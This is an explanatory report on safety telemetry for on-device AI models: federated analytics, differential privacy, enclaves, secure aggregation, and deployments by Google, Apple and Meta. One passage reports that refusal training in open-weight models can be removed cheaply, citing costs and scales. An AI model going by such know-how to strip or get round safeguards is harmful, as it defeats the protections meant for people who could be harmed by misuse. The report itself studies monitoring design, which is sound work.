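# Privacy-preserving safety telemetry for on-device AI systems

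## On-device AI and the signals it could send

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of in a company's data centre. The device stores the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and its processor uses them to turn a prompt into an answer, a step called inference. The prompt and answer do not have to cross a network, so the company that made the model ordinarily sees neither. This gives users more privacy and lets them work offline without paying for each request. It also means that nobody outside the device can notice when someone uses the model to do harm or when the model goes wrong.

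Safety telemetry would restore some of that visibility. It is any data a device sends so that someone else can learn about misuse or malfunction of a model on it. How much this data could reveal, and whether anyone could make a device send it, depends first on who controls the software around the model.

### Vendor-controlled and user-controlled models

Most people who have an on-device model got it as part of their device's software. Apple builds two into its current systems, AFM 3 Core with 3 billion parameters and AFM 3 Core Advanced with 20 billion. The larger model would strain a consumer device's working memory, so the device keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that a request needs. On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs inside a system service named AICore. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page for developers, AICore keeps the model up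 to date and passes both inputs and outputs through safety filters.

The Chrome browser also includes Gemini Nano and manages it with very little involvement from the user. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome measures the computer's graphics performance, picks a larger or smaller version of the model to match, and downloads it when a web page first calls for it. Chrome checks for a newer version every time it starts and deletes the model if disk space runs short. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome was placing a 4-gigabyte model file on people's computers without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on a Mac, deleted it, and saw it return several minutes later. Google replied that in February it had begun giving users a setting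 that permanently removes the model.

Vendor-controlled models are on-device models that ship inside an operating system or app whose maker controls the surrounding software and its updates. Users can often switch such a model off, but they cannot easily keep it and change the software around it.

A user-controlled model is one that the user downloads and runs in software they can change. These are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. People usually run them through a desktop program such as LM Studio or Ollama, or directly in llama.cpp, an inference engine that does the underlying computation.

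The same model can fall on either side of this line. The two smallest models in Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family are also the foundation of the next Gemini Nano, according to Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026). One person may therefore have a version sealed inside a system service, while another has a closely related version as an ordinary file on a laptop.

Google's AICore already examines what goes into Gemini Nano and what comes out, but it has no route for reporting. It keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them, and it has no direct internet access; its network requests go through a separate open-source app. Google could add a monitor in an update, but it would have to change a design that it advertises as private.

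Nobody holds an equivalent position over user-controlled models. LM Studio (2026) promises in its privacy policy that local chats never leave the machine and that the app contains no telemetry, though optional cloud features do send prompts out for processing. The app contacts the company when it checks for updates and when the user searches for or downloads a model. If the company added a monitor, a user who disliked it could open the same model file in llama.cpp.

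Apps from other companies are an intermediate case. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* invites developers to call the on-device model directly from their own apps. These developers write the code that sends the prompt to the model and receives the answer, so they could install a monitor there even if Apple never did.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider, by contrast, receives every request on its own servers. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how local models upset existing AI governance, says this allows the provider to log every prompt and response, continuously monitor for problematic patterns of use, and issue updates immediately when someone discovers a weakness. A provider can also close an account.

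In February 2026, Google's security researchers reported observing malicious programs that called the company's Gemini service during attacks and asked it to write code for specific tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). Google could see these requests because its own service received them. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes a ransomware prototype, built by academic researchers, that instead gets its code from an open-weight model through Ollama, so no AI company receives anything to inspect.

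A cloud system can also be designed to hide user data from its provider. Apple runs some models on servers, under a system it calls Private Cloud Compute, and promises that those servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. Such systems are useful technical precedents, but they differ from user-controlled models because the operator, rather than the user, decides what software the servers run.

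Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak reason to leave it unmonitored, because users can remove the refusals. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites one group that removed nearly all the refusals from models of up to 70 billion parameters for under $200, and another that did much the same to a smaller model with 100 training examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card. Developers have since begun to release models that resist such tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how well these defences work against real attackers, partly because researchers still struggle to measure how robust they are.

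### Misuse and malfunction

Either misuse or malfunction could set off a safety signal. In misuse, the model helps a user who wants something harmful. In malfunction, the model fails the user or someone else without anyone intending it.

The most serious documented misuse is generating child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic abuse. That figure covers all AI-generated material, not just the output of on-device models. But the analysts also describe tools that run entirely offline on ordinary computers, and say that detection is exceptionally difficult in those cases.

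The other case is cybercrime. Check Point Research (2026), the research arm of a security company, followed underground discussions in early 2026 and found criminals of varying skill investing in self-hosted models to escape the restrictions of commercial services. Local models still underperformed at the time, and the criminals' own conversations showed a gap between what they hoped to do and what they could do. Because the field is changing quickly, these findings are better evidence of the criminals' motive than of any lasting limit on their abilities.

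Malfunctions tend to be more mundane, and they affect far more people. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after weeks of complaints from the BBC and others, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. One alert, which appeared to come from the BBC, had falsely told some readers that the man accused of killing a health insurance executive had shot himself.

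It took an outside investigation to find a subtler failure. AI Forensics, a non-profit, fed Apple's on-device model large numbers of test texts and examined the summaries. According to its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, the model made up an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. Gemma3-1B, an open-weight model a third of the size, made up associations in 6% of cases.

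According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, Apple's summaries run on hundreds of millions of devices. AI Forensics could not measure how often hallucinated stereotypes appear in summaries of people's real messages, because its scenarios were artificial and deliberately ambiguous. Telemetry could provide that kind of number.

People discovered all four of these problems without any signal from a device. Analysts found images after someone had shared them, researchers read criminals' forums, readers complained, and an outside group ran its own tests. Outside observation evidently catches some problems, but it is harder to tell how many it misses, particularly when users keep the harmful output to themselves.

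Malfunction and misuse also differ in how people will behave towards a monitor. Someone harmed by a bad summary has no reason to hide it and may be glad to have it counted, while someone who uses a model for a crime has a strong reason to avoid detection. A system that works well for malfunction may therefore fail completely against misuse, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

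### Local inference is not the same as privacy

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested an assumption often made in arguments about telemetry, that a local prompt is private until somebody adds a monitor. The study ran four families of open-weight model on LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, placed a random marker in each prompt, and then searched the computer for the marker.

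In every test, researchers found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in the serving program's memory after the model had answered. Like much ordinary software, the program copies the text as it parses a request and fits it into a template, then releases the memory without overwriting it. When twelve users took turns on the same running server, the researchers recovered prompts from eleven of them. A patch that wiped the known locations of these copies reduced their number from 110 to 78, but the same eleven users remained exposed. After shutting the server down, the researchers found no copies in the memory they examined.

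By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log on disk, where the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off one setting stopped this. The researchers found no such files from Ollama.

A third weakness affects shared servers, but not someone who runs a model alone on a laptop. If the operator of a llama.cpp server has turned on conversation saving, one user with a valid key can restore another user's saved conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues succeeded in all 200 attempts. On 4 July 2026, the researchers counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

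These results apply to particular versions and settings, and the attacker in the memory and disk tests is another program already running under the user's account, such as a browser extension. The researchers also looked for prompts leaving the machine, including in 205 monitored Ollama sessions, and saw none. The provider does not receive local prompts, so telemetry could reduce their privacy. The study also shows that every component that handles a prompt can retain it, and a monitor would be another such component, with its own memory and possibly its own log.

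### The range of possible signals

A device could send very little or a great deal. In order from least to most revealing, the options are:

- Nothing. This is the position of LM Studio today for local chats, although even there an update check tells the company the app's version, the operating system and an IP address.
- A warning that only the user sees. A chat program might point out that an answer looks unreliable or that a request looks dangerous, and tell nobody else.
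- A population total, meaning a count or rate over many devices that should reveal nothing about any one of them. An example would be the share of news summaries in a given language that users marked as wrong last week.
- A device-level flag without content. Here the recipient learns that one particular device or account is under suspicion, and perhaps of what, but does not see the prompt.
- The content itself: the prompt, the answer or the image.

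The largest step is from a population total to a device-level flag, because the information is then about a person rather than a model. Even without the content, a flag that names a category of crime is already an accusation. The recipient also cannot tell a correct flag from a mistaken one without asking for the content, so a system that begins with flags alone will face pressure to collect more.

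Developers can use the totals to learn about models they cannot observe directly. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, give examples of what engineers at Google want to know: whether a translation model handles new slang poorly in one region, whether an image classifier does worse in certain lighting, and how often people ignore suggested replies. They plan to collect such figures for SafetyCore, the Android service that supports on-device protection against unwanted content. This plan is closely related to safety telemetry, though its purpose is to measure how well safety classifiers work rather than to look for misuse of a generative model.

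### Techniques for sending less

Federated analytics means computing statistics over data held on many devices without collecting the raw data centrally in readable form. Each device computes its own contribution, such as a 1 if the user rejected a summary and a 0 otherwise, and the operator learns only the combined result. Google uses this approach in its Gboard keyboard and Pixel Recorder app.

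Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents the operator from reading individual contributions by letting the server learn only the sum of many devices' values. Google's earlier versions required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited their use. In the version Gascón and Raykova present, each phone sends one encrypted message, the server adds the messages while they are still encrypted, and small groups of phones help decrypt only the total.

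A total can reveal information about one person. If a small town's count goes from 0 to 1 on the day a new resident arrives, neighbours can guess that the new resident was the person counted. Differential privacy limits this risk by guaranteeing that one person's data changes the probability of any output by only a bounded factor. Engineers usually meet this guarantee by adding random noise to the result. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the bound, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

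Hardware can also protect the contributions. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. Devices send encrypted data, and only the program inside the enclave decrypts it. But researchers regularly discover side channels, ways to work out what an enclave is doing from traces such as its timing, and Gascón and Raykova expect more such discoveries. They therefore combine enclaves with secure aggregation, so that a broken enclave would not expose anyone's individual data.

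An enclave helps only if the right program is running in it. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running, and another machine can check it. A phone could refuse to send its data until the check succeeds. Operators can pair this with a transparency ledger, a public log where they can add entries but not change or remove them, so that outsiders can see which programs an operator has approved over time. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that combines several of these techniques. Each device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. Outsiders can verify that the processing happens inside enclaves and that every released result is differentially private.

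These protections make it harder to find out what went wrong. An engineer who sees a failure rate climb from 2% to 4% will want to look at some of the failures, but they can't if the system works as designed. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) identifies secure aggregation and limited visibility as obstacles to monitoring in a related setting, where many devices jointly adapt models while each keeps its own data.

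Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device against a list or classifier set by someone else, and usually reports matches. It was first proposed for messaging and photo storage, as a way to find illegal images without breaking encryption in transit. Applied to an on-device model, it would check prompts or answers. The false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a detector wrongly flags, would matter a lot because a device handles far more innocent requests than criminal ones.

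### Five positions and four questions

People who accept all of the above can still disagree about what a personal device should send. There are five main positions:

- Send only population totals, so that developers learn how often a model fails without learning on whose device.
- Warn only the user, and let nothing leave the device.
- Report individual misuse, at least for the gravest crimes.
- Report nothing from personal devices, because a reporting channel is itself the danger.
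- Monitor outside the device, at the places where people obtain models or where harmful output surfaces.

They disagree about whether anyone can find rare misuse in data that hides individuals, and whether outsiders can verify that a monitor does what its maker claims and nothing more. They also disagree about whether the law keeps device scanning narrow once the technology exists, and whether the signal should go to the user, the vendor, an independent body or the police.

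## The case for sending only population totals

The engineers who build private analytics at Google, Meta and Apple start from the problem that a developer who has put a model on millions of phones knows little more than that it is running. Gascón and Raykova want to answer questions about drift (performance that declines as the world changes), hidden bias and everyday errors, all of which concern the model's behaviour across many people. An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and a regional bias is a difference in that rate between regions. A developer can learn both without reading anyone's messages.

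Laboratory tests provide only part of the answer. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) points out that synthetic test data may not represent what people really do with a model. AI Forensics faced the same limitation when it used artificial scenarios to test Apple's summaries.

The three companies built their systems to improve keyboards, voice recorders and email summaries, not to look for misuse of AI. The case for using the same methods for safety telemetry is that if totals are enough to improve a product, they may also be enough to detect when it is failing people.

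### Google's confidential federated analytics

Google first used what it calls confidential federated analytics in Gboard, its Android keyboard, which has to keep learning new words in more than 900 languages. Google wants to find the common new words without seeing the rare ones, which may be private.

Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, and Cheu and colleagues describe how a word gets from a phone to an analyst:

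1. The phone keeps a local list of typed words that its dictionary lacks.
2. Before sending anything, the phone fetches an encryption key and checks its origin. The key must come from a key service that runs in an enclave, and the software of that service must appear in a transparency ledger.
3. The phone encrypts its list and attaches an access policy, which names the programs that may process the data and fixes settings such as ε. The policy must also appear in the ledger, so Google cannot show one policy to the public and another to selected phones.
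4. The encrypted lists wait in ordinary storage. When Google starts an analysis, the key service uses remote attestation to check which program is running in the processing enclave. It releases the decryption keys only if the policy permits that program.
5. Inside the enclave, the program limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts the words and adds random noise to the counts. It discards every word whose noisy count falls below a threshold.
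6. The remaining words and their approximate counts leave the enclave in readable form.

The key service also keeps a record of which uploads an analysis has already used. Without that record, Google could run the same count a hundred times and average out the noise. The record is stored in the same memory as the keys, so an operator who wiped it would also destroy the keys and make the data unreadable.

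Choosing a limit on each phone's contribution is difficult. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one upload could add, so a lower limit allows less noise but discards more real data. Google's system sets the limit automatically at roughly the 83rd percentile of a sample of uploads.

Cheu and colleagues show that even the choice of limit could reveal private information about someone. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to the category "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". A dishonest operator could mix it with 82 invented uploads that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. If the system ranked all 100 uploads by their number of categories, Alice's would fall at the 83rd percentile, and a limit set there would reveal whether hers included "embarrassing". Google therefore makes the choice of limit differentially private as well.

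In Indonesian, the new method found 3,600 missing words in two days. Google's earlier method took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. The privacy guarantee also became stronger, going from ε = 10 per device per day to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. One device can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, so this limit fell from about 22,000 per day to 3 per week.

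However, these two figures describe different kinds of protection. Under the earlier method, each phone added noise before sending its report, so the weak guarantee held even if Google inspected every report. The new guarantee is much stronger, but it covers only what leaves the enclave. It relies on the server's hardware and fails if someone finds a way to look inside.

Google has since extended the system from counting to training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gboard's models now train faster and reach better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets. Phones used to compute adjustments to the model and upload those. Now they upload encrypted training data, and enclaves compute the adjustments. The access policy contains the full text of the training program, so anyone can read it in the ledger. A vendor that learned from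 a total that its model handled one region's slang badly could fix the problem this way. But more raw data now leaves the phone, and keeping it private from the company depends on hardware and encryption.

### A language model inside the enclave

A program can count words directly, but counting the problems in summaries requires reading them first. The phone could read them, but small on-device models do this less well and the extra work slows the phone down. In 2025, Google instead put a language model inside the enclave. The model reads each upload and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the topic is or whether the user seems frustrated. The system then counts the answers and adds noise, as it does for words.

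Google uses this in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Only users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting take part, and their phones upload some of their transcripts in encrypted form. Inside the enclave, Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, assigns each transcript to a topic. The model processes one upload at a time, and the software resets its working state after each so that nothing carries over to the next. The published topic counts have ε = 1.

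Tandon (2026), in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, illustrates the process with an invented voice memo about an insurance claim, full of names, phone numbers and addresses. The model reduces the memo to the label "reminder". Many people record reminders and business meetings, so the totals for those categories can leave the enclave. The total for a rarer category, encounters with aliens, stays inside.

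Google learned from this how Recorder transcripts divide among topics, which shows what people use the app for but not how often it goes wrong. Lagzdin and Ramage say the same set-up can run an "auto-rater", a second language model that judges the accuracy of the on-device model's summaries, but they do not report an error rate. The Recorder deployment is therefore good evidence that a company can compute private totals from free text, but much weaker evidence that it can use those totals to find malfunctions.

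Lagzdin and Ramage call ε = 1 a guarantee for each user, but Cheu and colleagues say in their technical paper of the same month that the system protects each upload separately. If one person's phone sent five uploads, the combined guarantee for that person could be as loose as ε = 5. A team can avoid this by scheduling each phone to upload only once per period, and Google planned to let the enclave group uploads by person.

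The access policy fixes the noise but not the model's instructions, which Google can change as often as it likes because the noise protects individuals whatever the model looks for. Outsiders can check that only noisy totals come out, but they would not know from the policy alone whether the model was asked about bad summaries or about drug use. The engineers consider this harmless because no answer can identify a person. It will be less satisfactory to someone who objects to a company learning sensitive facts about whole groups.

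The method is also limited in scale. Tandon reports batches on the order of 100,000 inputs, running on ordinary processors, and says that speed and memory make models above 20 billion parameters a significant challenge. Google plans to move the work to specialised AI chips with similar protections. Until then, the method is better suited to checking samples than to continuously checking everything that hundreds of millions of phones produce.

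Google's *Save & share recordings & transcripts* tells Recorder users that the app learns from aggregate topics "without your data being accessible to anyone, including Google". This is a fair description of the design as long as the enclave is secure, but a reader could easily conclude that the transcripts stay on the phone, when some leave in encrypted form.

### One-message secure aggregation

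In the Recorder system, a program on Google's servers handles individual people's transcripts in readable form, though inside an enclave. The secure aggregation protocol that Google presented in May 2026 avoids this, because the first number the servers can read is already a total.

Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Each adds a secret random number to its value, say 17, 5 and 30, so the server receives 18, 5 and 31, which add up to 54. If the server then receives the sum of the secret numbers, 52, it can subtract that from 54 to get the correct total, 2, without learning which phone held which value. The hard part is giving the server the sum of the secret numbers and nothing else about them.

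Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, set out a protocol of this design in detail. Each phone *i* has a list of numbers *x*ᵢ, picks a fresh secret key *k*ᵢ, and computes

*c*ᵢ = *a*·*k*ᵢ + *t*·*e*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ

Here *a* is a public random value, *e*ᵢ is a small random error, and *t* is a whole number larger than any possible total. The error makes it infeasible to work backwards from *c*ᵢ to the key. This is a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers regard as hard. When the server adds up what it has received, it gets

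Σ*c*ᵢ = *a*·Σ*k*ᵢ + *t*·Σ*e*ᵢ + Σ*x*ᵢ

Anyone who knows the sum of the keys can subtract the first term. Taking the remainder after dividing by *t* then removes the second term and leaves the total, Σ*x*ᵢ.

Each phone also encrypts its own key so that only a committee can decrypt it, and the server uses the committee to get the sum of the keys. The committee can consist of other phones, each holding a share of the decryption key. The server adds up the encrypted keys and sends the committee only the encrypted sum. Each member returns a partial result, and the server combines these to get Σ*k*ᵢ. Gascón and Raykova call the members' shares "hints". In their version, differential-privacy noise already masks the total that the committee helps to decrypt.

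The noise matters because encryption alone would not stop a dishonest server from inventing participants. The server could fake every phone except one, choose the fake phones' values, and subtract them from the total to get the real phone's value. With noise in the total, the subtraction gives only an approximate value.

A dishonest phone working with the server could also send the negative of the other phones' encrypted keys, so that everything cancelled except the key of one last honest phone. Bell-Clark and colleagues block this by making every phone prove that it knows its own key. The phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) later found in *WillowFold* that these proofs must meet a stricter condition than Willow's security argument had required, and closed the gap.

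When each phone sends only a single message, phones don't have to wait for one another. If 10 phones a second check in with the server, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then some of the early ones are offline. In Willow, the message for a list of 100,000 numbers is under 500 kilobytes, and the server takes about 0.4 seconds per phone. Hafezi and colleagues also greatly reduced the computation needed to check that the server has added correctly, so that the check takes under a second with 8 million phones.

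The protocol still depends on trust in the committee. Its members must not collude with the server, and a majority of them must be honest. Bell-Clark and colleagues assumed a committee of 100 in their tests. If the company that runs the server also writes the software on the committee's phones, the server and the committee are less independent than the protocol requires. This is one reason to add enclaves and public code.

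Secure aggregation also does less than the Recorder system. It can add numbers, but no language model can read an encrypted transcript in transit, so the phone has to reduce its data to numbers before sending anything.

### Measuring SafetyCore's classifiers

This limitation matters little for SafetyCore, because its classifiers, including those behind the Sensitive Content Warnings in Google Messages, already run on the phone. Engineers would use the planned totals to learn the "true positive" rate across many kinds of phone and user, then adjust the threshold at which a warning appears and send out an update.

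A count of warnings does not by itself give a true positive rate. Someone has to judge whether each warning was right, and only the user can see the image. A user who opens an image after a warning may think the classifier was wrong, or may simply want to see it. Gascón and Raykova say that Google will use "metadata indicative of the effectiveness" of SafetyCore's tools, but they don't specify which metadata. The usefulness of the totals will depend more on that choice than on the cryptography.

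Google will also have to explain the plan to users. Google promises in *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* that classification happens only on the device and that "the results aren't shared with Google". A noisy total over millions of phones reveals no individual result, so Google can argue that collecting one keeps this promise. But the total is still information about the results, and users could reasonably have understood the promise to mean that Google receives nothing. Any vendor that adds telemetry to a feature it has advertised as private will face the same problem.

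### Meta's PAPAYA

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2025) describes PAPAYA, Meta's system for this purpose, as a tool for statistics and monitoring. The phone does more of the work in PAPAYA than in Google's Recorder system. It computes what it can on its own data and sends only minimal data to Meta's servers, where enclaves process it. Earlier systems lost accuracy, allowed too few kinds of analysis and did not scale well, and Srinivas and colleagues designed PAPAYA to overcome these limits.

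Accuracy depends heavily on where a system adds its noise. In the central version, the server or enclave adds noise once, to the finished total. In the distributed version, every phone adds a little noise, and these small amounts together protect the total. In the local version, each phone adds enough noise to hide its own answer. Cheu and colleagues note that local noise makes the results less useful than central noise does. In a yes-or-no count over a million phones at ε = 1, central noise typically shifts the total by one or two, while local noise shifts it by about a thousand. An error of a thousand barely changes an estimated failure rate of 4%, but it would hide a problem that affected 50 people.

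### Apple's private polling

Apple accepts the larger error so that it doesn't have to trust an enclave with anyone's answer. It uses local noise to learn how people use Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. One of these, Genmoji, draws a custom emoji from a written description, and Apple wants to know which descriptions are popular so that it can test the model on them.

Apple learns which fragments of text are common by asking randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment. Each device sometimes gives the true answer and sometimes a random one, such as a different fragment or no match. Apple therefore cannot rely on any single reply, but the randomness averages out over many replies, which lets Apple identify the common fragments. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. The replies include no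 IP address or identifier that would link them to an Apple account.

This works for a short phrase such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", but not for a whole email, because hardly any two people write the same one. For longer text, Apple first uses a language model to write a large set of artificial emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends these to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its user's recent emails, picks the closest match and sends back a noisy signal of its choice. From these signals, Apple learns which artificial emails were picked most often. If the tennis invitation is picked often, the next round can include variants about football or another sport.

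The real emails never leave the device, which is a stronger promise than Google makes for Recorder transcripts, but Apple learns less as a result. Its polls show what a realistic set of test emails would look like. To find out how often the model summarises such emails badly, Apple has to run it on the artificial ones and examine the output. It would miss any fault that depends on details the artificial emails lack.

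Apple collects trends only from devices whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics, and it tells those users that the trends may concern content that Apple Intelligence has processed. Recorder also asks users first. Gboard, by contrast, lets device owners opt out of training its models, according to Daly and colleagues.

### Which malfunctions the totals reveal

Totals work best for faults that are common and leave a trace that a phone or a model can detect. A count will show if people start rejecting twice as many suggested replies after an update, or if a translation feature fails more often in one country than in its neighbours. The missing Indonesian words in Gboard are a modest example of a fault that engineers found with a private total and could then correct.

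An auto-rater would also detect faults that the user never notices. It could compare each message with its summary and count how often the summary added an ethnic or gender stereotype that was not in the message. This would supply the figure that AI Forensics could not get. But the rater would make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of summaries are seriously wrong, and that the rater catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would report an error rate of 5.75%. If the true rate then doubled to 2%, the reported rate would rise only to 6.5%. Developers could still see the increase, and they could correct the reported rate if they had first measured the rater's mistakes on test data. They would need to be especially careful when measuring bias, since the rater might share the stereotypes it was meant to detect.

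Engineers cannot look at the failures themselves, but follow-up questions can partly make up for this. After seeing the error rate rise, they could have the model in the enclave sort the bad summaries by type, such as wrong names, wrong numbers, or a joke taken literally. But each new count over the same uploads weakens the privacy guarantee, and the access policy limits how many times the system may use an upload, so engineers would often have to collect new data for the next question.

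A model may fail a small group badly without the population total showing it. The threshold that protects a person with an unusual word also removes data from a language community with only a few participating phones, and noise that hardly affects a national rate can obscure a local one. Engineers can collect data for longer or combine similar groups, but combining them may hide the difference they were looking for. Voluntary participation makes this worse if the people who agree to share data differ from those who do not.

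Population totals can also miss a single serious error. Apple's false news alert in the BBC's name was one bad summary among a vast number of ordinary ones, so it would barely have changed an error rate. If the same false sentence had appeared on thousands of phones, a system like Gboard's word counter could in principle have found it, but only if someone had set it up to count sentences in summaries.

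### Why the totals do not identify misusers

None of these systems can identify a person who misuses a model. Their designers intended this, though someone worried about crime will object to it. Apple presents its method's mathematical guarantee against discovering unique or rare prompts as a benefit. Lagzdin and Ramage write that even if a developer asked a question designed to single out one user, the statistics would not reveal the answer.

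There is a good reason for differential privacy to limit the influence of every person's data, regardless of what the data contains. An exception for criminals would require a component that identifies them, and that component could later be used to search for something else. A vendor that made the exception could no longer promise users that nobody can learn anything about them in particular. It might also lose the malfunction data, since most of these systems depend on volunteers.

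Designers who send only population totals also lose less ability to detect individual offenders than it first appears. A person who plans a crime can decline to share analytics, and a determined one can switch to a user-controlled model. The strongest objection concerns careless offenders who do neither. For the gravest crimes, a single victim matters, even if the case barely changes a rate. Defenders of totals-only telemetry can reply only that someone else should look for such cases, using another method.

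A developer could still learn about misuse in general from totals. The model inside an enclave could count how many requests to an image generator seek sexual pictures of a real person, and if that number rose, the developer would know to strengthen the model's refusals for everyone. But someone has to think of the category in advance. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, avoid this requirement for chatbot conversations by grouping similar conversations and describing each group, with differential privacy throughout. Lagzdin and Ramage expect their enclave system to gain this kind of private grouping too.

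Population totals can reveal a form of misuse only if it is common enough to rise above the noise. Dishonest participants could also send false answers to hide a trend or invent one, and the damage they could do depends on how many phones they control. The totals cover only vendor-controlled models and apps whose developers choose to take part.

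## The case for warning only the user

A population total can lead to a better model next month, but it comes too late for someone about to act on a bad answer today. The device can warn that person in time because it holds the message or answer in readable form. People who favour warning only the user want a detector that serves the person using the device. It may show a warning, blur an image or refuse a request, and nobody else learns of this unless the user reports it.

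Researchers argued over this idea in May 2024, when Google announced a test in which Gemini Nano would listen to phone calls for signs of a scam and alert the person being targeted. Several security and privacy experts saw it as a step towards client-side scanning. *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (nadim.computer, 2024) replied that software has examined private content locally for decades, as spam filters and face grouping in photo libraries do. It argued that the danger comes from reporting the results to others. Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to scan photos for child abuse material included reports to Apple and law enforcement from the start, whereas Google had designed its call detector to send nothing to anyone.

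The two designs, as their makers described them, do differ in this way. But the experts were mostly worried about what a local detector might become after an update or a new law, and the critique's only response is to call that worry speculative.

Google has since released the call detector on its Pixel phones. It is off by default, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns users that the detector will miss some scams. A similar detector for text messages is on by default.

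### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

Meta has documented Scam Alert, a feature of its WhatsApp messaging app, in unusual detail. Meta began a limited test in August 2026 and a general release on 8 December. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* that the release starts in countries where English is widely spoken, and that more languages will follow in 2027. Scam Alert is a precedent for safety telemetry from on-device models rather than an example of it, because it monitors messages from other people, not anyone's use of an AI model.

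The feature is off until the user turns it on. WhatsApp then downloads a small classifier to the phone to examine incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts. Meta trained the classifier on scam conversations that users had reported, and it uses both the wording of the messages and the structure of the conversation. In the technical description published with the August test, Meta promises that no message content leaves the phone for this check.

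*Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026) reports that if the classifier finds a likely scam, WhatsApp pauses the chat and shows a notice beginning "This may be a scam". Only the user can see this, along with where the sender is messaging from and whether the two share any groups. These details might reveal that a supposed local bank employee is writing from another continent.

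The user can then block the sender, report them or mark the chat as trusted. Marking it as trusted removes the warning and stops Scam Alert from flagging that chat again. The user can also send WhatsApp the last five messages they received, to help improve the classifier.

Notebookcheck calls the permanent trust setting a weak spot, because people make this decision under pressure, after a skilled scammer has drawn them into conversation. A scammer could coach the victim to press the button. WhatsApp could reduce the risk by letting trust expire after a few days, although users would then see some false alarms twice.

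### The two counts that leave the phone

Scam Alert warns the user privately, but it also sends some data to Meta. Each phone counts the warnings it displayed and the actions the user took after them, and WhatsApp receives approximate totals of both across all users.

Meta uses the warning count to detect when a new version of the classifier warns too often or too rarely, and the action count to see whether users agree with the warnings. These counts are only rough guides to accuracy, because a victim may dismiss a correct warning and a user may block a harmless stranger after a false one. Neither count includes scams the classifier missed. Meta also does not collect the number of innocent messages checked, so it can estimate the share of warnings users reject but not the false positive rate.

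The counts reach Meta by this route, which builds on the company's PAPAYA system:

1. The phone keeps the warnings and actions in a separate local store and turns them into counts for a set period, such as a day. It deletes the underlying records later.
2. At random times, when idle, the phone contacts Meta's server through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's IP address but cannot read the request, while the server can read the request but sees only the relay's address. An anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose.
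3. The server offers a list of measurements it would like. The phone compares the privacy settings of each with limits built into the app. These cover ε, the smallest permitted number of contributors, and δ, which roughly bounds the chance that the ε guarantee fails. If the settings are too weak, the phone refuses to take part.
4. As in Google's system, the phone checks the enclave's program against a public ledger before it sends its encrypted counts. Here a third party keeps the ledger.
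5. A first enclave gathers counts from many phones and passes them in batches to a second, which adds them to running totals and discards the individual counts.
6. The second enclave drops results from groups that are too small and adds noise to the rest. It also limits how often it releases results. WhatsApp receives only these noisy totals.

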